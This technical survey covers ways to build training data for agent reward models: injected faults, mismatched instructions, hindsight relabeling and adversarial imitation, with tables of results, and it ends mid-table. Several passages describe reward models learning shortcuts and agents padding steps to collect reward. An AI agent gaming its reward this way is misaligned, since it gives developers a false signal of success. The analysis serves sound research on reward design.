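A developer who creates a failure by altering an action knows where the mistake is. *AgenTracer* (2025) injects faults into successful trajectories for this reason, to train a model that locates the decisive error. After altering an action, the developer should run it in the environment, so that the later pages show its real consequences. If a language model writes the rest of the failure instead, it has to guess what the shop would have displayed, and the reward model can learn to tell guessed pages from real ones. It isn't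 clear which method ARMAP uses, because Chen and colleagues describe performing the modified actions in the environment in one place and prompting a language model to generate the failed trajectories in another.

Pairing a trajectory with another task's instruction avoids such traces. Suppose the failures for an instruction are successful runs for randomly chosen instructions. Then p−(h|x) is the average of p+ over all instructions, and the best score measures how much more typical the trajectory is of this instruction than of the others. A model that ignores the instruction can't do better than chance. But a random mismatch is usually obvious, because a run that buys speakers contains hardly any of the words in an instruction about sneakers. Every run is also complete, so the model doesn't learn to notice an unfinished task.

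Closer mismatches are harder to recognize. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for robots on such mismatches by pairing videos of successes with new instructions. For a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot, a language model might propose the instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, which earns partial credit, or to clean the pot, which earns none. Another model then checks the proposed labels. The method reverses hindsight relabeling by turning successes into failures.

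*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that each transformation used to synthesize failures teaches the reward model a different distinction. Training on videos played backward, for example, teaches a model to give reversed motion a low score, but a robot's real failures, such as dropping a cup, happen forward in time. According to the survey, synthesized failures also underrepresent subtle errors in how well or how safely the robot acts.

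Omissions are a similar problem for software agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) contrasts failures that change the shape of a run, such as an agent going in circles, with omissions, which look like ordinary text and tool use. A random walk resembles the circling agent, but not an agent that does everything else right but never chooses the size.

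*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds near misses into a test set for reward models. Some come from rules that drop a constraint or swap an entity. Others come from making small edits to the agent's text in a high-scoring trajectory, without changing the recorded tool calls or their results. These small edits keep a reward model from rejecting the failure because of its length or formatting. They suit tasks in which the agent's reply is part of the result. If the task is only to buy sneakers, a trajectory with the same tool calls and results still buys the same sneakers, even if the agent explains the purchase poorly.

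Real failures avoid the artifacts of editing, which is one reason to collect them at scale, as Sun and colleagues did for OS-Shepherd, or to take them from the current policy. But a reward model can learn shortcuts from real failures too, such as judging by length. An agent that can't find the right page often keeps trying until it runs out of steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts 707 trajectories in AgentRewardBench that exceeded their step budget, 94% of which human annotators had labeled failures. Length predicts failure well, but a reward model that relies on it will score a quick wrong purchase above a slow correct one.

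### Mismatched instructions and random walks in ProgRM

*PROGRM* (2025) uses both mismatched instructions and random walks to train reward models for agents that operate the WikiHow app on a phone. Two language models attempted the training tasks and produced 7,725 trajectories. To balance the data, the developers synthesized failures of both kinds, and synthesized successes by inserting or removing pointless actions such as scrolling down and up again. When the agents never succeeded at a task, the developers wrote a successful trajectory by hand. The final set has 5,729 successes and 4,709 failures, and about a quarter of the whole set was synthesized or written by hand.

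The successful runs contain 79,718 steps, about 14 per run, and the failed runs contain 127,384, about 27 per run. A model could therefore tell many successes from failures by counting steps. The developers sampled only about 63% of the steps from failed runs for training ProgRM, but each sampled step still came with the complete list of earlier actions, so the length of the run remained visible.

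ProgRM, short for progress reward model, predicts what fraction of the task is complete after each step. The reward for a step is the gain in predicted progress:

r_t = Prog(s_t; g) − Prog(s_(t−k); g)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, g is the task, and k is 1 in the main experiments. With k = 1, the undiscounted rewards in an attempt add up to its final progress minus its initial progress. Aimless scrolling should therefore receive no reward, while useful steps in a failed attempt still receive some.

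The training labels come from comparing successful runs of the same task. An algorithm groups similar runs and extracts the longest sequence of actions each group shares, called a recipe. It then matches each trajectory to the recipe that fits best. A step that matches position κ in a recipe of length L gets the label κ ÷ L, and any other step keeps the label of the last matching step. Suppose the recipe for buying sneakers is to search, open the product, choose the color, choose the size and press Buy. If an agent completes the first three actions and then takes unrelated ones, the first three steps get 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the later steps all get 0.6.

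The recipe can also give the maximum progress label to a run that narrowly fails. If the agent opens the wrong product but then chooses the color and size and presses Buy, the last action matches position 5 of 5, so the formula, taken literally, labels the run 1.0. A second version of ProgRM takes its progress labels from milestones that the WikiHow environment reports instead of from recipes.

The developers compared both versions with an outcome model trained on the overall success or failure of each trajectory. The environment determined the true outcomes, and the failure recall here follows from the published error counts:

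| Reward model | Success recall | Failure recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 92.0% | 46.8% | 71.1% |
| ProgRM, labels from recipes | 96.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| ProgRM, labels from milestones | 92.5% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The outcome model accepted more than half of the failures. The comparison isn't clean, however, because each reward model apparently judged attempts by its own policy. The share of true successes differs between the rows and equals the success rate of the policy trained with each model. The developers also changed the labels but not the failures, so the table can't be used to determine what the mismatched instructions or the random walks contributed. The policies differed less, with success rates of 58.7%, 59.3% and 62.0% on 150 test tasks. The recipe version beat the outcome model by a single task.

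In one of the remaining errors, both the outcome model and the recipe version of ProgRM gave high scores to some runs in which the policy gave an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up. This error is consistent with the gap in the data, because random walks and randomly mismatched instructions would not usually produce a run that is correct until one wrong tap.

### When the failure is an acceptable solution

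The more closely a synthesized failure resembles a success, the more likely it is to be a mislabeled success. Suppose a pipeline alters the sneaker purchase by choosing a different product. If that product is also waterproof, soft-soled and under 90 dollars, the agent has completed the task, but the label is still "failure". Pairing a run with another task's instruction can cause the same problem when the tasks overlap. For example, a run that finds an article and bookmarks it also completes the task of finding the article.

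Random mistakes of this kind do limited damage. If 10% of the failures are really successes drawn from p+, then p− = 0.9 f + 0.1 p+, where f is the distribution of true failures. The ratio p+ ÷ p− can't exceed 10, so the score can't rise more than 2.3 above the constant. But the ranking stays the same, because the ratio still rises whenever p+ ÷ f does. Mislabeling a random share of the successes also preserves the ranking, as long as the two error rates total less than 100%.

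Systematic mistakes are worse. If the demonstrations always use the search bar and only the failures browse by category, the scorer that best separates the two sets penalizes browsing, even when it leads to the right shoes. More data of the same kind only reinforces the penalty. People also find such cases hard to judge. Sun and colleagues report that annotators often disagreed about successful runs that took a convoluted path.

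Developers don't agree on how to treat wasted steps either. The ProgRM data includes runs with pointless scrolling as successes, while Xiao and colleagues label a run a failure if it continues after the task is complete. If the extra steps leave the purchase unchanged, an outcome reward should still be high. Labeling the run a failure teaches the reward model to judge efficiency as well as success.

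One precaution is to choose mismatches by their similarity to the original. *CounterAlign* (2026), on robot control, uses different similarity thresholds to decide which relabeled examples are close enough to count as positives and which serve as hard negatives. But similarity is only a proxy, since "size 8" and "size 9" are almost identical as text, yet buying one instead of the other is a failed purchase.

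Trajectories wrongly labeled successful cause the opposite problem, and human review doesn't eliminate them. For *The Art of Building Verifiers*, an expert rechecked 30 of the better-looking trajectories that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labeled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. With so small a sample, the true share of failures among such trajectories could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. In one case, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to accept the kind of mistake that near misses are meant to expose.

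### Few experiments vary only the failures

Controlled comparisons of different kinds of failure are scarce. ARMAP, UI-Genie and ProgRM all include ablations, but none keeps the successes fixed while changing the kind of failure. In UI-Genie's main result, its reward model reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and success recall) of 82.1% on whole trajectories, against 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best prompted judge in the comparison. Some of that lead may come from training on similar corruptions, because 400 of the 450 failures in the test were made by the same corruption procedure as the training failures, and only 50 were real failed runs.

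The closest test comes from robotics. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rate robot videos from 1 to 5. They combined successful demonstrations from many robots with real, human-scored successes and failures from one robot platform. The training data also included synthesized failures, some or all of which they then removed. The figures are average errors on the five-point scale.

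| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without videos cut short | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthesized failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on synthesized failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made practically no difference on real attempts. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single platform are too narrow and that synthesized ones provide the missing variety. That is plausible, but the failures in the rest of the benchmark come from the same synthesis pipeline, although people verified them. A shortcut is another likely explanation. Without synthesized failures, every training video from the other robots had a score of 5, so the model could learn to give high scores to anything filmed in those laboratories. The ablation also changes both the amount of training data and its composition.

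Studies disagree about how similar injected faults are to real ones. *Aegis* (2025) injected errors into systems of several cooperating agents and converted the trajectories into vectors with a small text-embedding model. The real and injected failures were heavily mixed, with a separation score of 0.11, where 1 would mean two distinct clusters. But a reward model is trained to find differences, and may detect some that a general-purpose embedding misses. *DataTrace* (2026) compared types of fault in data pipelines instead, and found no overlap between the injected faults and ten real incidents. The real ones were almost entirely logical mistakes that raised no error message. Failures with similar text can therefore contain different kinds of mistake.

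Experiments on policy training provide indirect evidence. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) kept two correct answers per prompt fixed and varied the incorrect ones. Incorrect answers in a readable format raised the policy's average score by 1.64 points, while answers the checker couldn't parse raised it by only 0.03. This is consistent with the pairwise loss, in which an easily recognized failure soon stops contributing. Realistic errors may not be enough, though. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted mistakes into training examples to teach models to correct their own. The method failed, even though the inserted mistakes covered nearly all the errors the models made on multiplication problems.

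## How can a recorded trajectory be matched to a task it accomplished?

A training pair also needs a success, meaning a trajectory with an instruction that it carries out. An agent told to buy soft-soled sneakers fails if it buys a firm-soled pair, but the same trajectory would have succeeded if the instruction had been to buy firm-soled sneakers. ARMAP gets its successes through hindsight relabeling, which keeps the trajectory and changes the instruction to match.

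The idea comes from robots that learn to reach positions. The robot earns a reward only if it ends up close to the goal, which rarely happens early in training. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) describes the original remedy, a 2017 method called hindsight experience replay. The method stores each attempt again with a different goal, a position the robot reached later in the same attempt. This is valid because the goal does not affect how the arm moves. It also requires no judgment, because a program can replace the goal with the position the robot reached.

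Matching a trajectory to a language instruction is harder because one trajectory satisfies many instructions. The same purchase fits an instruction to buy sneakers, to spend less than 90 dollars, or to test the checkout, so matching requires a way to choose among them.

### Choosing among the tasks that fit

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, proved that this choice is a problem of inverse reinforcement learning. They start with a set of tasks, where each task ψ has a known reward R_ψ(h) for a trajectory h and a prior probability p(ψ). An agent working on ψ produces trajectories with the probability

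P(h | ψ) = (probability of the environment's responses) × exp(R_ψ(h)) ÷ Z(ψ)

Z(ψ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The environment responds in the same way whatever the task, so this factor drops out when Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(ψ | h) ∝ p(ψ) × exp(R_ψ(h) − log Z(ψ))

This formula is the standard way to infer what an agent was trying to do in one form of inverse reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and colleagues derived the same formula by asking which assignment of tasks to a fixed set of trajectories brings the data closest to what an ideal agent would produce across all the tasks. Relabeling the trajectories with it never moves the data further from that ideal.

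Z(ψ) is large when many trajectories earn a high reward on ψ, so subtracting its logarithm penalizes tasks on which a high reward is easy to get. If R is 0 for a success and minus infinity for a failure, and the shop always responds to the same actions in the same way, then Z(ψ) is the number of action sequences that accomplish ψ. The table applies the formula to the seven-step sneaker purchase, with invented numbers.

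| Instruction | How often users ask for it | Sequences that accomplish it | P(ψ given h) | Without Z | Without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy sneakers | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8.3% | 90.9% | 0.01% |
| Buy waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue, size 9, under 90 dollars | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Type this query, open the second product, read its description, go back, choose this color and size, press Buy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 8.3% | 0.01% | 99.0% |

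A good relabeler needs both Z and the prior. Without Z, it chooses the vague instruction, which is common and which the trajectory satisfies. If it leaves out the prior instead, it chooses an instruction that merely lists the clicks, because only one sequence of actions can satisfy such an instruction.

The robots needed neither because an attempt has only one final position, so only one goal has a probability above zero and Z makes no difference. The problem appears when tasks overlap or use different reward scales. In an example from Li and colleagues, one task's reward is always 1 higher than the highest reward on any other task, so a relabeler that picks the task with the highest reward will assign every trajectory to that task.

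Z can rarely be computed exactly, so both groups estimate a task's difficulty from other trajectories. Eysenbach and colleagues average exp(R_ψ) over a batch of trajectories. Li and colleagues sample candidate tasks and choose the one on which the new trajectory outranks the largest share of recent trajectories. In their simulated navigation and robot-control tasks, this method reached higher final performance than the baselines with as little as 20% of the interactions.

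The theory has two limits for training a reward model. It assumes the reward for each task is already known, but that is what the developer hopes to learn. It also only compares tasks with each other. If rewards are graded, a trajectory that does every task badly is still matched to the one it does least badly, so a match doesn't prove success.

A language model that relabels trajectories writes each instruction without a list of tasks or an explicit reward. Its training has probably given it some idea of what users ask for, but it has no estimate of Z unless somebody provides one. A developer could adapt Li and colleagues' method by testing each new instruction against other recorded trajectories and rejecting it if most of them accomplish it too. The three pipelines below instead rely on prompts, filters and the agent's own attempts.

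### Alternating between labels and actions

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, wanted to help agents on unfamiliar websites without any human demonstrations. They used one language model, PaLM 2, in four roles with different prompts: explorer, labeler, agent and filter. The main version works as follows:

1. The explorer takes up to 15 actions without an instruction.
2. The labeler reads the trajectory and writes an instruction for it.
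3. The filter judges whether the two match. If they do, the pair becomes a demonstration.
4. If they don't, the agent attempts the new instruction. This produces a new trajectory, and the process returns to step 2, for up to five rounds.

Aimless exploration often fits no sensible instruction, but when the agent attempts even a poor label, the new trajectory tends to be more purposeful and so easier to label. Alternating between labeling and attempting resembles Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that draws two quantities in turn, each given the latest value of the other. If the labeler drew instructions from P(ψ | h) and the agent drew trajectories from P(h | ψ), the pairs would eventually follow the ideal distribution, including its correction for easy tasks. However, there is no particular reason to expect a prompted model to match those probabilities. Over many rounds, the influence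 of the starting trajectory would also disappear, along with the variety that exploration provided.

Murty and colleagues tested the demonstrations on the ten hardest tasks from a set of 55 in MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages such as a date picker and an email inbox. They retrieved demonstrations with similar instructions and put them in the agent's prompt, without training the agent. The average score rose from 46.8 without demonstrations to 53.0 with labels from a single pass and 61.0 with the full loop. On ToolQA, a set of questions that require databases, calculators and other tools, the best version gained only a little over 2 points.

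Label quality was a weak point because the same model did both the labeling and the filtering. Murty and colleagues checked the MiniWoB++ demonstrations by hand and removed those that did not achieve their instructions. This added another 7 points, about half the gain from the whole method.

### Exploring before there is a task

Reverse task synthesis also begins with exploration, but derives each instruction from a single action. In *OS-Genesis*, a rule-based program works through the buttons, menus and text fields of phone apps and websites, using GPT-4o only to fill in text. The program saves a screenshot before and after each action. GPT-4o then writes a low-level instruction for the action, such as "click the dropdown to display options", and proposes a high-level task that could include this step, such as configuring the application's settings.

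The second step replaces the click with a purpose, which helps keep the instruction from merely narrating the action. But the exploration has shown only that the menu opens, not that the user can change the setting. GPT-4o therefore attempts each high-level task from the beginning, and this new attempt is the trajectory that enters the data. Because the instruction is written before this trajectory, there is no particular reason to expect the two to match, unlike in hindsight relabeling.

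That is the purpose of GPT-4o's grade from 1 to 5, which it bases on the task, the low-level instructions for all the steps and the last three screenshots. During training, the probability of sampling a trajectory is proportional to its grade:

P(h_i) = R_i ÷ (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)

This is a mild preference. If half the trajectories had a grade of 5 and half had a grade of 1, one in six training samples would still come from the half graded 1. That may be fine for training a policy, but it doesn't sort trajectories into successes and failures.

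*OS-Genesis* compared the grades with those of human annotators on 100 web and mobile trajectories. The rank correlation was 0.81 for mobile and 0.80 for web, where 1 would mean the same order. The grades therefore agreed well with the annotators' about which trajectories were better. But the correlation is weak evidence about false successes, because a judge that graded every trajectory one point too high would have the same correlation.

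The table shows the success rates of policies built on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model. For the first two data sets, GPT-4o proposed tasks after seeing only the opening screen of an app or site. For the second, it also wrote tasks modeled on these.

| Training data | AndroidWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Tasks proposed from the opening screen | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| The same plus further generated tasks | 9.8% | 5.4% |
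| OS-Genesis | 17.4% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o carried out the tasks in every case, so most of the difference probably comes from the instructions. The lead is large on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the policy trained on OS-Genesis data completed 26 of 241 tasks and the untrained model completed 18, with one attempt each.

In another comparison, GPT-4o carried out 500 tasks written by people. Policies trained on those trajectories did worse than policies trained on an equal amount of OS-Genesis data. The paper suggests that the human-written tasks sometimes didn't fit what the apps could do at that moment, and that tasks derived from real actions are more likely to fit.

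### Giving failed runs a new instruction

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applied hindsight relabeling to runs that most developers throw away. The pipeline has four stages:

1. A detector sorts each failed run into one of six types, such as an incomplete task or a tool error, and discards runs with no useful observations or with serious flaws such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved and found, using only facts from the observations.
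3. GPT-4o mini writes a new instruction from this list and rates its own confidence that the run satisfies it. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, then reads the trajectory and gives a second rating. Both must reach a threshold, for which 0.5 worked best, and there are up to three attempts.
4. A program formats the accepted pairs for training.

The pipeline relabeled 2,144 of 3,000 failed GPT-3.5 runs on WebArena for less than $3 in total. Three doctoral students judged a sample of the new pairs without seeing the original instructions. They rated 97.1% of 137 accepted pairs as valid on WebArena and 96.0% of 132 on ToolBench, a benchmark for calling online services. Four of the WebArena pairs were invalid, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The filter also discarded good data, since 39% of the pairs it rejected were valid.

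Ding trained policies on 500 successful runs, with and without the relabeled failures, and tested them on 200 WebArena tasks not used in training. Adding the relabeled failures raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17.8% to 26.5% and GPT-4o's from 22.3% to 29.9%. On ToolBench, the 7B model's score rose from 61.2% to 72.6%.

### A policy can learn from the wrong instruction

All three pipelines produce data for policies, and the policies' gains are only weak evidence that the instructions match the trajectories. On ToolQA, Murty and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations retrieved for each question so that trajectories and instructions no longer matched. The agent scored 40.9 without demonstrations, 41.4 with the shuffled ones and 42.2 with the matched ones. Some of the benefit seems to come from seeing valid actions, whatever the instruction, though differences this small may be due to chance.

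Ding's ablation on WebArena points the same way. "Invalid" is the share of accepted pairs that the human raters rejected.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Success | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | – |
| Failed runs with random instructions | 20.4% | – |
| Relabeled, without the confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Relabeled, with one judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Relabeled, with two judges | 26.5% | 2.9% |

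Random relabeling scores 2.6 points above training on successes alone, nearly a third of the full method's gain, though Ding describes it as harmful because it scores 6.1 points below the full method. A policy can evidently learn how to operate a website from a run paired with the wrong instruction.

This is not enough for a reward model, which has to learn whether a trajectory matches its instruction. If successes and failures were both paired with random instructions, the model could still learn what a tidy run looks like, but not how to tell whether the run did what the user asked. Label errors that lower a policy's score by a point or two may therefore do more damage to a reward model.

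Data for training a policy also lacks the failures needed to teach a reward model how they differ from successes. ARMAP creates failures by altering actions, while Sun and colleagues built OS-Shepherd's data by collecting attempts at synthesized instructions and having judges separate the successes from the failures. A failed run that has been relabeled provides both kinds of example, because it succeeds at the new task and fails at the original one.

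### One run as both success and failure

Let h be the run that bought firm-soled sneakers, x_old the original instruction to buy soft-soled ones, and x_new the instruction to buy a firm-soled pair. The run fails x_old and accomplishes x_new, so a reward model can train on

loss = −log σ(R(x_new, h) − R(x_old, h))

Ding builds the same pairs but uses them for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. This method replaces R(x, h) with β × log [π(h|x) ÷ π_ref(h|x)], which measures how much more probable the trajectory is under the policy π than under a reference policy π_ref. These pairs accounted for 2.5 points of the WebArena result.

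A separate reward model benefits greatly from having the same trajectory on both sides of the comparison. Possible shortcuts, such as a short run, a neat ending or the original agent's wording, are then identical on both sides. Any term in the score that depends only on the trajectory h cancels out in the difference, so the model learns nothing from it.

A term that depends only on the instruction cancels in ARMAP's pairs but not here. If GPT-4o mini wrote every x_new and people wrote every x_old, the model can lower its loss by recognizing GPT-4o mini's style, without using the trajectory. Ding's relabeler has to match the style and complexity of the original, which should weaken this cue, but subject matter can also reveal which instruction is new. Ding grouped the instructions by meaning and found three groups, including price-range comparisons, that contained relabeled instructions but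 none from the original successes. If none of the failed instructions fell into these groups either, a reward model could learn to score every price-range comparison as a success. A simple test for such cues is to train a scorer on the instructions alone. If it distinguishes the new ones from the old with more than 50% accuracy, the instructions contain a shortcut.

The cue disappears if every instruction appears equally often as a success and as a failure. This takes a second run, one that did buy soft-soled sneakers:

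| | Run that bought firm soles | Run that bought soft soles |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy sneakers with soft soles" | failure | success |
| "Buy sneakers with firm soles" | success | failure |

To do better than chance on this square, a model has to compare the instruction with the trajectory. But the square works only if the new instruction names what was different about the purchase. If the relabeler drops the requirement and writes "buy sneakers", both runs accomplish that task, and the bottom-right label is wrong.

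Easy instructions also cause trouble in Ding's version. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and π is the best possible policy under the penalty for departing from π_ref. The quantity Ding compares then equals the reward minus β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(reward ÷ β) over the reference policy's attempts. If the reference policy always accomplishes the new instruction, β log Z(x) is 1 and the success scores 1 − 1 = 0. If it never accomplishes the original instruction, β log Z(x) is 0 and the failure scores 0 − 0 = 0. The two scores are equal under the ideal policy, so anything training learns from such a pair comes from something other than success.

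The failure label can be wrong too, because the official rules of web benchmarks miss many true successes. If 150 of 1,000 attempts truly succeeded, rules with the error rates that Lù and colleagues measured would reject about 66 of them, or about 7% of all rejected runs. A relabeling pipeline that relied on such rules would teach the reward model that these correct runs failed their original instructions, and more careful relabeling can't fix that error.

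### What goes wrong in the new instruction

The easiest fault to see is narration, where an instruction describes actions without giving a reason for them. For example, one of Murty and colleagues' synthetic instructions is to search for cars and then visit the second search result. Narration is harmless on MiniWoB++, where real instructions are similar. But a reward model trained on narrated instructions can learn just to match their words to the actions, and this fails when a user states only a goal.

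An instruction can also be natural but unlike what users ask. On the part of ToolQA about scientific papers, the synthetic instructions tended to be broad questions, such as how to compute graph similarity. The test questions required specific numbers, and the agent answered none of them correctly. Murty and colleagues suggest providing a little information about real instructions, which amounts to improving the prior p(ψ).

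Easy tasks are harder to rule out. In one of Ding's examples, the user originally wanted an Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a Michelin star, vegan dishes and late opening hours on Sundays. The new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the account of the judges' reasoning says that the run meets the dropped requirements "vacuously". The relabeler makes the match by enlarging the set of runs that would pass, which is the opposite of discounting easy tasks. Web tasks in *OS-Genesis* took 4.5 steps on average, about half the 8.7 steps for tasks proposed from the opening screen. Fewer steps don't prove that a task is easier, but they are a reason to check whether it is.

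Invented details are less common when the relabeler works from evidence. Ding allows the extractor to list only facts from the observations. When Ding replaced the extractor with a simple rule that copied the observations, the share of invalid pairs rose from 2.9% to 6.0%.

A more serious mistake appears in an example that Ding prints as a success. The agent had to list the user's open GitLab issues with no update in 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for those with a recent update, got 8, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The new instruction is to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted this instruction, with confidence 0.86 and 0.91, because the 11 issues and their details appear in the trajectory.

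But the agent never gave the user that list, and the number in its answer is wrong for the new instruction. The pipeline's explanation of the original failure also seems wrong. It recorded that no issue met the 30-day condition, but the correct answer was 3 (11 issues minus 8 recent ones). The judges apparently checked whether the observations contained the requested information, not whether the agent delivered it. If they do this consistently, a reward model trained on their labels will learn to accept any run where the right page appeared on the screen.

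### Checking the match independently

Ding's main defense against invalid pairs is the second judge. The share of valid pairs on WebArena rose from 94.1% with one judge to 95.6% when the second judge was the same model at a different sampling temperature, and to 97.1% when it was a different model. One would expect this order if different models make different mistakes. But the samples are small, with 10 invalid pairs for the single judge and 4 for the two different models. The second judge improved the policy by 0.8 points, or fewer than two of the 200 test tasks.

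The published algorithm also allows the least certain relabelings to skip Qwen's check. Qwen has to confirm a new instruction if GPT-4o mini's confidence in it is at least 0.5. If the confidence is between 0.4 and 0.5, the algorithm keeps the instruction as a fallback and can accept it without consulting Qwen. Removing the fallback would be simple, and losing those pairs would matter little because many failed runs are available.

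Another check is to run the agent again. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) builds a library of written advice for agents from their past runs. A language model proposes a new task that a failed run would have solved, and the agent then attempts it. About half of the failing runs become passing ones this way.

A pass shows that the agent can do the new task, which rules out many invented or impractical instructions. It doesn't show that the recorded run accomplished the task, since the agent may do something different the second time, as Kirtania and colleagues acknowledge. A failure is also ambiguous, because either the relabeling was wrong or the agent was unlucky. The safe course is to put the new run in the data and discard the old one. The new run still has to be judged, but a benchmark's own checker was written for the original task.

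In a simulated environment, a developer can avoid much of this by relabeling from the underlying state. In WebShop, a program could look up the attributes, options and price of what the agent bought and build the instruction from them, just as the robot's new goal came from its final position. The program could use the same data from other runs to find which ones also satisfy the instruction, and so how easy it is to satisfy. A language model would only have to rephrase the list of requirements as a request, and a program could check the purchase against the original list.

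## Can the agent's own attempts serve as the failures?

An agent that is still learning keeps producing attempts that are worse than the demonstrations. A developer can use these as the failures and train a reward model to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the agent's. This requires no edited trajectories, no new instructions and no checker. But it assumes that the agent's attempts are always worse than the demonstrations, which becomes less true as the agent improves.

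The approach comes from imitation learning, as a remedy for the errors that compound when a policy only copies demonstrations.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a policy copies its demonstrators and makes a mistake on 2% of steps while it is on pages like those they visited. Its first mistake takes it to an unfamiliar page, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. Step t is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.98^t, so the expected number of wrong steps in an attempt of H steps is

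(1 − 0.98) + (1 − 0.98²) + … + (1 − 0.98^H)

This comes to 0.5 wrong steps for the seven-step sneaker purchase and 18.8 for a 50-step task. A policy that recovered from each mistake immediately would make only 0.14 wrong steps in the first task and 1 in the second. For short tasks the sum is close to 0.02 × H² ÷ 2, which explains the worst-case quadratic growth.

Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, but they still drift from the expert's behavior. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) compared an expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two smaller models trained to imitate it on programming tasks. The researchers converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the smaller models' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then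 kept rising. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own attempts stayed small throughout. The histories include the models' own writing, so some of the distance comes from differences in style rather than in the situations the models reached.

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent attempts the task, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the agent reached, and the policy trains on those answers. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), this reduces the growth of the error from quadratic to linear. But the expert must be available during training. Adversarial imitation also trains on situations the agent reaches, but it needs only recorded demonstrations.

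### A reward from telling two groups apart

The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like inverse reinforcement learning, it alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, and its reward comes from a classifier called the discriminator. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the discriminator first learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy to produce behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the discriminator trains again on the agent's new attempts.

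By the density-ratio result derived earlier, an ideal discriminator's score is ℓ, the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes a given action in a given situation than the agent does. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare several ways to turn ℓ into a reward, including these:

| Method | Reward for a step | Reward when expert and agent are equally likely to take it |
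|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.69 |
| AIRL | ℓ | 0 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | −0.69 |

The choice matters when attempts vary in length, as they do on the web. GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent can collect more reward by adding steps, at least until the discriminator learns to recognize the padding. The reward in the bottom row is always negative, which encourages the agent to stop early, possibly before buying anything. Chirra and colleagues avoided the issue in simulated robot tasks by fixing every attempt at 1,000 steps, but found that a fixed length hurt performance considerably in small arcade games.

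### InversePRM

Choudhury applies this idea to language-model agents. A direct version would learn a reward for each single step and then run reinforcement learning to find out which actions lead to more reward later. InversePRM skips the intermediate reward and learns the process reward directly, as Q(s, a), the expected reward still to come when the policy takes action a in situation s. The single-step reward is the difference between two successive values:

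r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next actions a′)

Here s′ is the situation after the action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and Q takes the values 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 over a three-step attempt. The single-step rewards are then 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to the 2.0 predicted at the start.

Each round has three stages. In the first, the expert's steps form the positive set. The current policy attempts tasks, and its steps join a negative set that also contains the steps of all earlier policies. The policy then proposes a next action a′ for every step in both sets, because Q has to predict what this policy would do next.

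In the second stage, the reward model learns to classify the steps. With d = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), the loss is

loss = −(average of log σ(d) over expert steps) − (average of log(1 − σ(d)) over agent steps)

The paper has a plus sign before the second average, which would raise the scores of the agent's steps. This report uses a minus sign to match the classifier that the paper's text describes.

The third stage trains the policy to maximize Q, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The policy proposes two responses in the same situation, the reward model ranks them, and a preference-optimization step makes the better one more probable. Because Q includes future reward, an action that no expert took can still score well if it leads back to situations like those in the demonstrations. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong product can learn to press the back button,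 even if the experts never made that mistake and so never had to press it.

Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, where the agent reads text and types commands such as "go to shelf 1". The expert, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with feedback from GPT-4o, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The learning policy and the reward model each had 3 billion parameters. AgentPRM, the comparison method, estimates Q from the environment's success signal, using 70,000 attempts and no demonstrations.

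| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
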